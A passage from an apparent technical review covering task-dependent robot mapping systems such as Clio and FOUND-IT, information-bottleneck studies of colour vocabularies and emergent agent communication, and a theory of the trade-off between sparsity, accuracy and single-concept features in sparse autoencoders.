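The objects on Clio's map have CLIP vectors instead of word labels. People can read the task list and look up which task an object matches best. For example, three objects in the office belong to the task "something to cut paper". A user can learn from this what the objects are for, but not whether they are scissors or knives, or why the system grouped certain pieces together. On the ontology-based map in the previous section, a reviewer could at least read the link from "sand" to "beach".

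Clio also groups places into regions by the same method. The researchers evaluated these regions using room names as tasks. Clio did slightly better than a purely geometric method in the office and in a large university building, where some areas have no walls between them. It did worse in the apartment, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.90, because it split rooms that the walls already separated correctly.

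Tonetti, Kneip and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-SG*, tested Clio's regions in larger spaces and found them much less accurate than those of their own system. They scored regions by their overlap with the true region of the same name. On recordings from a university campus, Clio scored 14.4% and Prior-SG 43.8%. One cause is that Clio describes every visible place with a vector for the whole image. If a dining room fills most of the image, Clio also describes the living room behind it as a dining room. Prior-SG uses smaller parts of each image but also forms regions differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the bottleneck causes.

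Prior-SG also names its regions. A language model turns the robot's task into a list of regions, each with the objects it should contain and its likely neighbors. The system then looks for the division of the map that best fits both this list and the camera images. In one home, a task about listing the property for sale produced ordinary rooms. A hospitality task joined the living and dining rooms into one guest area, and a task about leaks and electrical faults produced regions such as "Kitchen Sink and Stove Appliance Zone".

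This suggests that task-dependent symbols can also be readable, if the system starts with the names and fits them to the sensor data. But the evidence that the division into regions can change with the task comes from a demonstration in a single home. In the scored tests, Tonetti and colleagues gave the system the correct list of region names.

### What the task list leaves out

Clio receives its tasks at the start and treats anything that matches none of them as background. Suppose a firefighting drone's task list mentions only people and fire engines. Clio could merge a propane tank with the shed beside it, since neither is relevant to the list. If the crew later asked where the tank was, the map would have no separate object for it.

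A longer task list would help only with needs someone has foreseen. As Quartey points out, a fact can matter to a task without appearing in the instruction. A robot told to move a book to a sofa may need to know what blocks its grip, or whether the book will be stable where the robot puts it down.

The tasks on the list also have to be simple and name the relevant objects, according to *ASHiTA* (2025). ASHiTA instead breaks a broad task into subtasks while it builds the map. It has to do both at once because the right subtasks depend on which objects are available, and the objects worth mapping depend on the subtasks.

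### Compressing further for a fixed list

*Bayesian Fields* (Maggio and Carlone, 2025), one successor to Clio, keeps the fixed task list but improves how the map uses it. Maggio and Carlone note that Clio treats CLIP's scores as probabilities, though they are not. They examined the scores for relevant and irrelevant images and found that each set follows a bell curve. For their maps, they set the average at 0.27 for relevant pieces and 0.20 for irrelevant ones, with a standard deviation of 0.035 for both.

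With these values, a score of 0.27 is about 7.4 times as likely for a relevant piece as for an irrelevant one. The system starts with a 5% probability that a piece is relevant and updates it with each new view. One view that scores 0.27 raises the probability to 28%, a second to 74%, and a third to more than 95%. This update treats the errors in different views as independent, which is optimistic if, for example, the same object blocks part of every view.

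Bayesian Fields then merges pieces by the same rule as Clio. In the apartment it kept 37 objects and reached a strict recall of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the better version of Clio. Its information about what things are took up about 3 megabytes, compared with 1,739 megabytes for a system that stored CLIP vectors throughout the scene. But Bayesian Fields took 12 minutes to map the apartment, even though it started from a finished 3D reconstruction.

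Bayesian Fields saves memory by storing each object's relevance to the listed tasks and discarding the CLIP vectors. This also ties the map more closely to those tasks, because the system would have to process the images again to measure an object's relevance to a new task.

### Forming objects on request

FOUND-IT, a 2026 system by Maggio and colleagues whose regions the previous section described, takes the opposite approach and forms objects only after a request. While the robot explores, FOUND-IT stores selected camera images, each with one vector. When someone asks for "keyboard", it retrieves the images that best match the word, outlines the keyboards in them, and adds these to the map. Finding one object takes about a tenth of a second. In a scene with a heart made of metal washers, the query "heart" returned one object and "washer" returned 45.

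In Clio's three test scenes, FOUND-IT's strict recall matched Clio's best result in the cubicle, at 0.89, and exceeded it in the other two. Its boxes also fitted the true objects more closely. But the researchers reworded some of the tasks, dropping the word "get", which confused their segmentation network, and adding phrases like "pile of" where the correct answer was a whole pile. Users therefore set part of the granularity through their choice of words, instead of leaving it to the merging algorithm.

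FOUND-IT can also work with a language model that decides what to look for. On a benchmark of multi-step household tasks, this combination found the right object for 40% of the steps and completed 19% of the tasks without an error, compared with 22% and 9% for *ASHiTA*. Both systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, so newer models would probably do better.

Waiting for requests also has drawbacks. FOUND-IT has to keep its images, so it compresses the scene only when it answers a question. It also adds objects to the map only when someone asks for them, so a commander can't review a complete list of objects before a mission. Clio's map provides such a list, although its objects have no names.

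The system in *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) falls between these approaches. By default it builds a coarse map from a fixed list of object types, but it switches to a slower, more detailed mode when the robot reaches an area that probably contains something the task requires.

Quartey also favours choosing an abstraction only when a task gives a reason to, but warns that stored observations help only if they include the missing fact. If the camera never saw the back of a shelf, no later query can recover it. Quartey therefore suggests that a robot treat failures as a signal to look again. For example, a robot that repeatedly finds no way to grasp a book could inspect the space around it and add whatever is in the way to its description of the scene.

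## Colour words and invented signals: are human vocabularies inefficient?

Clio's objects suit the robot's tasks but have no names. A machine can get names by adopting human words, and research on colour suggests that this can involve almost no loss of efficiency, even though nobody designed those words for machines. In a recent experiment that seems to show the opposite, teams of simulated agents that had to use a prescribed code took about 50% more steps than teams that invented their own.

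### Measuring a colour vocabulary

Some languages have little more than words for black, white and red, while English has many colour words. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) asked whether each language's colour vocabulary is as accurate as one of its complexity can be. They used data from the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies named 330 colour chips, and similar data for English.

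In their model, a speaker sees a chip and chooses a word to communicate its colour. The speaker's "meaning" is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the chip, because people are slightly uncertain about the exact shade. The distribution lies in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two similar colours roughly matches how different they look. The listener knows how speakers use each word and pictures the average of the meanings the chosen word could express, weighted by their probability.

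If M is the meaning, W the word and U the colour itself, the model measures two quantities in bits:

complexity = I(M; W)

accuracy = I(W; U)

A language that uses a single word for all colours has zero accuracy and zero complexity, while one with a separate word for each chip has the greatest accuracy and complexity. The average distortion, or how far the listener's picture diverges from what the speaker meant, equals I(M; U) − I(W; U), so each additional bit of accuracy removes one bit of distortion.

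The best vocabularies minimize I(M; W) − βI(W; U), the information bottleneck objective with colour as the target. The best vocabulary has a single category at β = 1 and gains more as β grows. Plotting the accuracy of these vocabularies, I(W; U), against their complexity, I(M; W), gives a curve that no language can rise above.

### How close languages come

For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the value of β that fitted it best and compared the language with the ideal vocabulary for that value. The average shortfall was 0.18 bits. The best-fitting β averaged 1.03, so accuracy seems to carry only slightly more weight than simplicity in these languages. At that point on the curve, a small increase in complexity raises accuracy by about 97% as much. Adding words beyond that point improves accuracy by less.

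A small shortfall would mean little if almost any sensible vocabulary came close to the curve. To check this, the researchers made 39 variants of each language's colour vocabulary by shifting all its categories together around the colour wheel. Each variant has the same number of words but different boundaries between them. For 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary had a better trade-off than every variant. If the position of the boundaries made no difference, this would be expected for only one language in 40, or 2.5%.

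The model also explains why speakers of one language often disagree about colours between two categories. If they call a blue-green chip "blue" half the time and "green" the other half, the word carries less information about the chip, which lowers complexity. The listener loses little because both words are about equally inaccurate. A machine's predicate that switches from false to true at an exact shade would therefore match human usage poorly near the boundary.

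### What the colour result depends on

The calculation depends on how often people have to communicate each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated these frequencies from the naming data, which risks making the languages look more efficient than they are. They reduced this risk by testing the estimate on languages they had not used to make it. When they instead assumed that all colours were equally common, the average shortfall rose only to 0.24 bits, but the ideal vocabularies resembled the real ones much less. The dissimilarity score, where 0 means identical naming, was 0.39 instead of 0.18.

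The researchers also used the same frequencies for every language, although a community of fishers and a community of weavers may talk about different colours. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) explains colour vocabularies partly by what speakers need to talk about. The theory also gets at least one detail wrong. It predicts that yellow should be among the first categories to appear, but the simplest languages in the survey have words for black, white and red, and no dominant word for yellow.

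Colour may be an unusually easy case, because people with normal vision see colours in much the same way. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the same model to names for objects and animals, and found that a sequence of efficient vocabularies matched some aspects of how languages build up their animal names.

Researchers still disagree about whether the pressure that makes languages efficient comes from each generation of learners or from everyday use (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, 2022). *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes efficient colour naming to both. This matters for machines because a term that a committee wrote into a manual last year has had little of either pressure. The colour result is therefore weaker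 evidence that technical vocabularies are efficient than that ordinary words are.

### Agents trained under the same pressures

Zaslavsky and colleagues suggested in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) that the information bottleneck principle could also guide how machines represent the world. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game without showing them any human words. The codes the networks invented balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This efficiency depended on the networks having to use discrete signals, but it does not seem to require anything specific to human biology.

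*Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposed training agents to balance utility, informativeness and complexity. Utility is success at the task. Informativeness is how well the listener can reconstruct what the speaker observed, whether or not the task requires it. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in full.

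In their colour game, a speaker sees a slightly blurred colour and sends one symbol, and the listener has to pick that colour from a pair. As the researchers raised the penalty on complexity, the agents moved from fine distinctions to a handful of broad categories, and at each stage their code was close to the theoretical limit. The codes also resembled human colour vocabularies. The average dissimilarity between a human language and the nearest of the agents' codes was 0.15, compared with about 0.4 when the agents trained on the task alone.

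Tucker and colleagues took the colour space, the frequency of each colour and the amount of blur from the earlier study of human languages. This in effect gave the agents human colour perception and human needs, which helped them become human-like. The experiment shows that similar vocabularies can follow from these conditions, but not what would happen with a different sensor, such as an infrared camera.

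In a harder test, the agents communicated about photographs from a collection of 25,000, each with about 36 English names supplied by people. Tucker and colleagues checked whether images that were close together in the agents' code also had English names with similar meanings. The match between the code and English improved as the messages became more informative, and peaked when they conveyed about as much information as the English names. Beyond that point, more detailed messages described the images better but matched English less closely.

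Pressure to be informative also helped the agents communicate about kinds of object they had never seen in training. This is an argument for general-purpose words, and a task list like Clio's cannot capture it. A vocabulary needs extra bits to describe more than the current task requires, but some of those bits may be useful for later tasks.

### Could people use the abstractions?

Even when a code has human-like categories, its symbols have no names. Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, tested whether people could at least recognize which level of detail suited a task. They trained networks to represent small pictures of clothes using a limited set of prototypes. At high complexity, a network had several prototypes for a single class, such as two types of handbag, while at low complexity it merged classes.

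The researchers then gave the networks a new task, sorting the clothes into tops, shoes and everything else, with only one labelled example per class. Accuracy peaked at about 70% for a network of intermediate complexity. More detailed networks needed more examples, and cruder ones had lost distinctions that the task required. With fifty examples per class, the most detailed networks were nearly as accurate as the best, so the choice of complexity matters mainly when labelled data is scarce.

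Eighty people, in four groups of twenty, tried to choose the best of four versions of a network for this task. Of those who saw pictures of the prototypes, 55% chose correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw only a graph of the network's errors in reconstructing images. Guessing would give 25%. But people did no better than chance when the pictures came from a network with a different architecture. Two methods that both limit complexity can therefore differ greatly in how readable their results are.

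Even with the better pictures, nine people out of twenty chose wrongly. The study tested whether people could judge a level of detail, not whether each prototype matched a human category. At low complexity, one prototype covered T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses. The researchers had grouped dresses with trousers and bags under "everything else", so this prototype would have mixed two of the categories the user wanted.

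Complex descriptions also take more effort to understand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, showed people simplified maps of a grid of 25 squares, each worth a different reward. The maps grouped the squares into one to eight regions. Participants then ranked features of the reward by importance, planned a route and completed a standard mental workload questionnaire.

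The more distorted the map, the worse people understood the rewards. The correlation between distortion and ranking accuracy was −0.83 on a grid with random rewards and −0.97 on one where the rewards declined steadily from a single square. More complex maps were associated with a higher workload on the random grid (a correlation of 0.53). On the regular grid the correlation was only 0.23 and not statistically significant, perhaps because a regular pattern is easy to take in however many regions it has. An extra bit per patch of ground may be trivial for a drone to store, but it may make the map noticeably harder for a commander to read.

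### An invented code against a prescribed one

The evidence that human-style symbols are inefficient comes from *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang wanted to challenge the "language of thought" hypothesis, the idea that thinking consists of operations on language-like symbols. Zhang argued that if two machines worked together better with a code of their own than with a human one, their thinking was probably not language-like.

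In the experiment, two agents started in fixed corners of a five-by-five grid with a treasure in a random square. Both had to be on the treasure's square at the same time. Each agent could see its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and at every step it sent one of four symbols. In one condition, the agents learned for themselves when to send each symbol. In the other, a fixed rule chose the symbol based on the treasure's direction from the sender, with one symbol for each quadrant.

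Zhang trained both kinds of team for 500 rounds and repeated this ten times. Over the last 100 rounds, the teams with an invented code needed 28.7 steps on average and those with the prescribed code 43.2. The "efficiency attenuation rate" is the difference as a share of the lower figure:

(43.2 − 28.7) / 28.7 = 50.5%

The paper's conclusion describes this as "50.5% fewer steps" for the invented code, but the actual reduction is about 34%.

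To measure how readable the invented code was, Zhang trained a classifier to infer a sender's situation from the symbols. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for the prescribed code. Much of the information the classifier failed to recover was probably missing from the messages. Two of the four symbols made up 77% of the messages, so if the four situations were equally common, no classifier could have identified more than about 73% of them from single symbols.

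### Was the prescribed code a fair stand-in for language?

The task does not require communication, because each agent can see the treasure and can walk there and wait. This takes at most eight moves. The agents moved randomly 10% of the time, which would add a little, but both kinds of team were far slower than a pair would have been if it had ignored its messages and taken the direct route. The experiment had no condition without messages, so it cannot show that the invented code helped.

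The difference may instead reflect how quickly the agents learned. Each agent's network takes its partner's symbol as an input, and the agent has to learn to ignore the symbol if it is useless. Ignoring it could be easier when two symbols account for most of the messages than when all four are equally common, as they were under the prescribed rule. If so, longer training might have reduced the gap.

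Zhang attributes the gap to the agents having to translate their internal states into human symbols. But the teams with the prescribed code trained with it from the start, so they had no earlier code to translate from.

The prescribed code was also a poor substitute for language, as Zhang partly acknowledges by calling it a simple mapping. People can choose what to mention, combine words and stay silent. They would probably say "I'm there" or "wait for me", but the code had no symbol for either. A fairer comparison would give agents a task that requires communication and a vocabulary that people chose for that task.

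The paper's figures on complexity are also inconsistent. Zhang reports that the invented code reached an entropy of 2.6 bits and was richer than the prescribed one. A four-symbol code can carry at most 2 bits per symbol, and because 77% of the messages used only two of the symbols, the maximum here is about 1.8 bits. By this measure, the invented code was simpler than the prescribed one.

### When agents need to talk

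Other experiments have used tasks in which messages matter. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), agents search mazes for a hidden target and learn to send the messages that will most reduce their partners' uncertainty. When the researchers cut the channel's capacity from 128 bits per step to 4, these agents' success rate fell only from 73.5% to 64.4%, while the rate for agents that broadcast everything they saw fell from 67.6% to 28.6%.

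The invented messages formed clusters that the researchers could label "dead end", "three-way fork" and "target". An efficient code thus made distinctions that people already have words for, presumably because people in a maze need the same information. Nobody tested how much performance would change if those words replaced the messages, but it would probably fall less than with a code that named only quadrants.

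Researchers can also try to read an invented code after training. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes an algorithm that groups messages by a known property of the images they refer to. It then looks for positions where the symbol is always the same within a group, ignoring positions that never change in any group. If every message about a circle has the same third symbol and other messages do not, that symbol probably means "circle". This works only for properties the researchers thought to list, so it can miss a distinction they have no word for.

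### Agreement on labels

Two agents can use the same labels and still represent the world differently, as an experiment on emotions found. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), two agents received recordings of actors' faces and voices, along with simulated signals from their own bodies. One agent's recordings were of men and the other's of women.

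The agents played a naming game. For each emotional event, one agent proposed a label, and the other compared how well this label and its current one explained its own internal state. The second agent always accepted a label that fitted at least as well as its current one. If the new label fitted only half as well, the agent accepted it with a probability of 50%. The agents then adjusted their categories to the labels they had accepted, and swapped roles.

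The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose from 0.01 without communication to 0.51 with the naming game. The agents' internal representations hardly changed. A score for how similarly the two agents arranged the events internally went from 0.18 to 0.22, which was not a significant difference. The researchers' explanation is that one label per event carries enough information to coordinate categories but not to reorganize the representations beneath them.

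Agreement was almost as high, at 0.49, when one agent's body responded to happy events with the signals of an unpleasant state. The ability to refuse a label also mattered. When the agents had to accept every proposal, kappa was only 0.22, and their categories matched the emotions the actors had portrayed less well than if the agents had never communicated.

This result suggests that machines can learn to apply a term to the same cases as people without perceiving the world as people do, which is all that human match requires. That is encouraging for anyone who wants machines to use human terms, although these labels were arbitrary signs rather than human words, and a kappa of 0.51 leaves plenty of disagreement. Agreement on past cases is also weak evidence of agreement on new ones, because two agents that arrange events differently may apply the same label differently to unfamiliar events.

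### Needs and frequencies

The findings on colour and on invented codes are compatible, because a vocabulary's efficiency depends on what its users need to communicate and how often each situation occurs. Tucker and colleagues illustrate the role of needs with a passenger who can use only two words to tell an inattentive driver about the angle of the steering wheel. If the driver only has to keep the car straight, the best words are "straight" and "veering". If the passenger wants to convey the angle as precisely as possible, the best words divide the circle into two halves, such as left and right. Either pair may be useless for the other purpose.

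Colour words depend on their purpose in the same way. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* derives colour categories for recognizing types of object in photographs, such as apples or bananas. Two shades can share a word if they are equally good evidence for the same objects, however different they look. A robot that checks whether bananas are ripe would need several words for shades of yellow and none for blue. English colour words would be a bad choice for it, although they may be close to ideal for people.

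A mismatch in frequencies is easier to fix. The earlier code for patches of ground, with 0 for burning, 10 for bare and 11 for grassy, averaged 1.5 bits when half the patches were burning. Where 85% are grassy, 10% burning and 5% bare, the same code averages 1.9 bits. Giving grass the one-digit code reduces this to 1.15 bits without changing what any of the words mean. The crew would not notice the change, because the software could still display the same three words.

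When a vocabulary does not fit its users' needs, the boundaries between its words' meanings have to change, and changing the length of the codes cannot do this. For example, a passenger who has only the words "left" and "right" needs a third word to tell the driver that the car is going straight.

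## Sparse autoencoders: a proof that single-concept features can cost efficiency or accuracy

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves, at least in simple cases and under certain assumptions, that a description in which every part stands for a single concept has to be longer or less accurate than one that mixes concepts. The treasure game, with its prescribed code, could not show that readable symbols are inherently inefficient. The theory is about sparse autoencoders, which researchers mainly use to study language models, not robots, but it is the most direct formal treatment of the trade-off between interpretability, efficiency and distortion.

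### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector. The vector represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each number contributes to many unrelated concepts and is hard to interpret alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts this vector into a longer list of "features", nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the decoder rebuilds the vector by scaling each active feature's direction by its activity and adding the results. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the vector accurately with few active features.

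A feature is monosemantic, or pure, if it stands for one concept, and polysemantic, or mixed, if it stands for several. Researchers name a feature by looking at what activates it, which is easier when the feature is pure.

The method also works on the latent states of robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies it to a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Information about the gripper may be spread over several of the network's numbers, and the autoencoder is meant to collect it in one feature.

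### Adding a third budget

For Mencattini and colleagues, the rate R is the average number of active features, and the distortion D is the average squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Polysemanticity, P, compares the directions of the features with those of the true concepts. It is zero if every feature lines up with exactly one concept. The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function combines the three:

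R*(D₀, P₀) = min R(θ), over all autoencoders θ with D(θ) ≤ D₀ and P(θ) ≤ P₀

Setting P₀ to zero allows only pure features, while setting it to infinity allows any amount of mixing and leaves the usual trade-off between rate and distortion.

The idea of a third budget comes from image compression. The reconstruction with the smallest error often looks unnatural, so *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) adds a limit on how far the statistics of the output may differ from those of real images. In a fire-map version of their simplest case, 10% of patches are burning. A receiver who gets no message makes the fewest errors by marking every patch "not burning", which is wrong for 10% of patches and leaves the map without any fires. To show a realistic share of fires, the receiver has to place them at random, which raises the error rate to 18%.

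Blau and Michaeli proved that, under mild conditions, perfect realism requires a higher rate at some level of distortion. They also proved that when distortion is measured as squared error, perfect realism at most doubles the distortion at any given rate.

### Flames and smoke

No such limit exists for pure features, as the smallest possible example shows. Suppose each of a drone's training images shows both flames and smoke with probability q, and neither otherwise. Each concept that is present adds a component of length 1 to the vector, and the two components are perpendicular, so leaving one out adds 1 to the squared error.

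| Features | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed feature, "flames and smoke" | q | 0 |
| Two pure features, "flames" and "smoke" | 2q | 0 |
| One pure feature, "smoke" | q | q |

Two pure features are as accurate as the mixed one but need twice the rate. Using only one pure feature keeps the rate the same but misses the flames every time, which raises the distortion from zero to q. No fixed multiple can bound that increase, because it starts from zero. The extra rate has no fixed limit either, since ten concepts that always occurred together would need ten pure features or one mixed one.

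In this example, representing flames and smoke separately requires more active features but doesn't increase Shannon's rate, which is measured in bits. The two pure features are always on or off together, so anyone who knows the state of one also knows the state of the other. If q is 0.3, a good code needs 0.88 bits per image to transmit either the mixed feature or the pure pair.

Counting active features also leaves out how many features there are to choose from. Identifying one feature out of 4,096 takes up to 12 bits, and one out of 65,536 takes up to 16. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, warn that judging autoencoders only by error and sparsity favours extremely wide ones. They suggest judging autoencoders by how short and accurate their explanations are instead.

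The number of active features may measure a reader's workload better than a machine's. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) justifies limiting this number partly because nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms, however clear each one was. If the number does reflect the reader's workload better, the conflict in this example is partly between two aspects of interpretability, clarity and brevity, since the report can either use two clear labels or be shorter but vaguer.

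### What the theorems establish

The more general of the paper's two main theorems is that tightening one budget can never improve the others. For example, a stricter limit on polysemanticity cannot lower the rate needed for a given distortion. This is because anything that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one, which is also why R(D) never rises as D grows.

This argument requires no assumptions about the data, but it also doesn't depend on what P measures. It would work just as well if P were the autoencoder's file size. The argument also doesn't show that pure features always reduce efficiency or accuracy, because it allows the reduction to be zero.

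The other theorem puts a lower bound on that price. It assumes that the true concepts are known, that their directions are at right angles, and that each concept is either present or absent. Features can write only whole concepts, not fractions of them. An autoencoder with pure features then has two options for each concept that is present. It can activate a feature, which adds 1 to the rate, or leave the concept out, which adds 1 to the squared error. On average,

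D + R = expected number of active concepts

In the example, this number is 2q, and each pure option in the table adds up to it. The equation does not hold for the mixed feature because it represents two concepts but counts as only one feature.

Now take the best autoencoder of any kind whose rate is at most k. Suppose that some pure autoencoder can match its distortion, but none can do so with a rate of k or less. Mencattini and colleagues prove that every pure autoencoder that matches it satisfies

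R ≥ (expected number of active concepts) − δ > k

where δ is the largest distortion of any pure autoencoder that is still accurate enough. With flames and smoke, k is q and δ is zero, so the bound correctly gives a rate of at least 2q.

The claim that the rate must exceed k only restates the starting assumption. The theorem adds the size of the excess. Whether there is any excess depends on the data, particularly on which concepts occur together.

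### When mixing pays

A slightly larger example has three concepts and room for only two features. Roads appear in half of the images. Flames appear in 30%, always with smoke, and smoke appears without flames in another 20%. The best pure autoencoder keeps smoke and roads and leaves out flames, which gives a distortion of 0.3 and a rate of 1. If a mixed feature for "flames and smoke" replaces the one for smoke, the autoencoder makes errors only when there is smoke without flames. Mixing therefore lowers both the distortion, to 0.2, and the rate, to 0.8.

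Mencattini and colleagues derive the general conditions for three concepts. In this comparison, mixing flames into the smoke feature lowers the distortion if smoke occurs with flames more often than without them. They conclude that the benefit depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. If flames appeared in 60% of images regardless of smoke, the two would be uncorrelated, but mixing could still lower the distortion. If only 40% of smoky images contained flames, mixing would not lower it, even if flames almost never appeared in images without smoke.

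*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributed the mixing of concepts within a feature to correlation between those concepts. In its simplest test, an autoencoder with a single feature learned from data containing two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature contained only the first. When the second concept appeared only with the first, and in only 20% of those cases, the feature contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the concepts tended not to occur together, the feature contained a negative amount of the second.

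The all-or-nothing model predicts a pure feature in that 20% case, because adding the whole second concept would usually be a mistake. The two papers also differ in how they treat the "bias", a constant vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Mencattini and colleagues set it to zero. When it isn't fixed at zero, the bias can represent how common a concept is on average. Mixing concepts in a feature then helps only if they rise above or fall below their averages together, which correlation measures. Correlation may therefore be the better guide for autoencoders that have a bias and can mix concepts in any proportion.

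### Does a larger vocabulary solve the problem?

With a third feature, the autoencoder in the example could have pure features for flames, smoke and roads, giving zero distortion and a rate of 1.3. It could also have one feature for "flames and smoke", one for smoke without flames, and one for roads. Distortion would still be zero, but the rate would fall to 1. The third feature removes the loss of accuracy, but penalising active features still favours mixing concepts.

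Chanin and colleagues describe this pattern, known as feature absorption, in language models. A feature that seems to mean "cities in the USA" may stay inactive for New York and Detroit because more specific features activate instead. Similarly, a drone's "smoke" feature could stay inactive whenever there are flames. Someone who named the feature after looking at a few smoky images would have no reason to suspect this.

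Other theoretical work suggests that single-concept features can be efficient. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree in a field, which they have to call a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words are more efficient if the concepts occur in many different combinations.

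To test whether real features behave this way, the researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that convert text to vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoder had close matches in every larger one, which suggests that they were not just arbitrary mixtures. But some general features deteriorated at medium sizes. For example, the feature for words beginning with "a" lost some of those words to narrower features, though it recovered in the largest autoencoders. The deterioration disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller autoencoders more active features. This fits the trade-off, since more active features mean a higher rate, and the features became purer.

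*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that in one idealized setting, each unit in the most efficient network represents a single concept. In this setting, the network has exactly as many units as there are concepts, its activity can't be negative, and it minimizes the energy this activity uses. The paper concludes that whether efficiency conflicts with representing one concept per unit depends on the circumstances, especially on whether the network has enough units.

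### Experiments with known concepts

Mencattini and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space, using seven random seeds. Requiring purer features led to worse combinations of rate and distortion, and the effect was larger when more of the data contained several concepts at once. The lower bound assumes that the concepts' directions are at right angles to one another, which is impossible for 20 concepts in six dimensions. The experiment therefore doesn't test the bound, but it suggests that the trade-off extends beyond the idealized setting.

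Tests on artificial data also show that low distortion is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three types of autoencoder on data built from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders accounted for 67% to 73% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the concepts.

### Measuring purity in a real language model

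Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers estimate purity indirectly. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine such measures using published scores for autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma. (The paper also mentions GPT-2, but its figures are for Gemma.) They compared pairs of autoencoders in which one was at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion, and better on at least one. They expected the better one to have more mixed features, and counted how often each measure indicated the opposite. A random measure would indicate the opposite half the time.

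The table shows four of the nine measures. TopK autoencoders activate a fixed number of features for each input, while ReLU autoencoders activate a varying number and are trained with a penalty on feature activation.

| Measure | TopK: wrong direction | ReLU: wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 89% | 99% |
| Spurious correlation removal | 61% | 86% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
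| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

No measure clearly passed, and automated interpretation did worst. In this method, one language model describes a feature in words and another uses the description to predict when the feature will be active. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known attribute such as a person's profession, did best on the TopK autoencoders.

However, the theorem does not justify the expectation behind this test, because it concerns the purest autoencoder possible within each budget, not every pair of trained autoencoders. A badly trained autoencoder can use more features, make larger errors and mix more concepts than a good one, so even a perfect measure of purity would fail the test on that pair. The result for automated interpretation could mean that the measure is flawed, or that some of these autoencoders were better than others in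 all three respects.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked several of the same measures more directly, using artificial data whose true features are known. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few features can remove a false association from a classifier, gave a perfect autoencoder a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing was more reliable, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 between its scores and how closely the learned features matched the true ones. Automated interpretation comes closest to measuring how well features match human concepts, but Chanin could not check it this way because the artificial concepts have no meaning to describe in words.

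Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 autoencoders with their own variant of automated interpretation. A language model read a description of a feature and had to rank three examples by how strongly they activated it. It ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activity, compared with 64.1% for the rest and about 17% for guessing. The features a reader would meet most often in an explanation were therefore slightly less clear than the others.

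### What carries over to world models

When training penalizes each active feature, merging concepts that usually occur together reduces the penalty, but people may need them separate for the exceptions. Flames and smoke can share a feature without adding distortion as long as every training image contains both or neither. But when a patch of ground smoulders without flames, the merged feature either falsely indicates flames or misses the smoke. The distortion measured on the training data is zero, so it doesn't reveal this problem.

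A better algorithm would not help here because, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg point out, no method can separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. Mencattini and colleagues therefore argue that reducing polysemanticity without a higher rate or distortion requires different training data. For the drone, this would mean collecting images of smoke without flames. A designer could also define the two symbols in advance, as a mission or an ontology does, but the system would still need examples or a rule to tell them apart.

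The size of the loss in efficiency or accuracy carries over less well to symbolic world models. A true-or-false predicate takes one bit to store whichever value it has, whereas a sparse autoencoder is penalized only for active features. The theory also treats all concepts as equally important, so missing a road counts as much as missing a fire.

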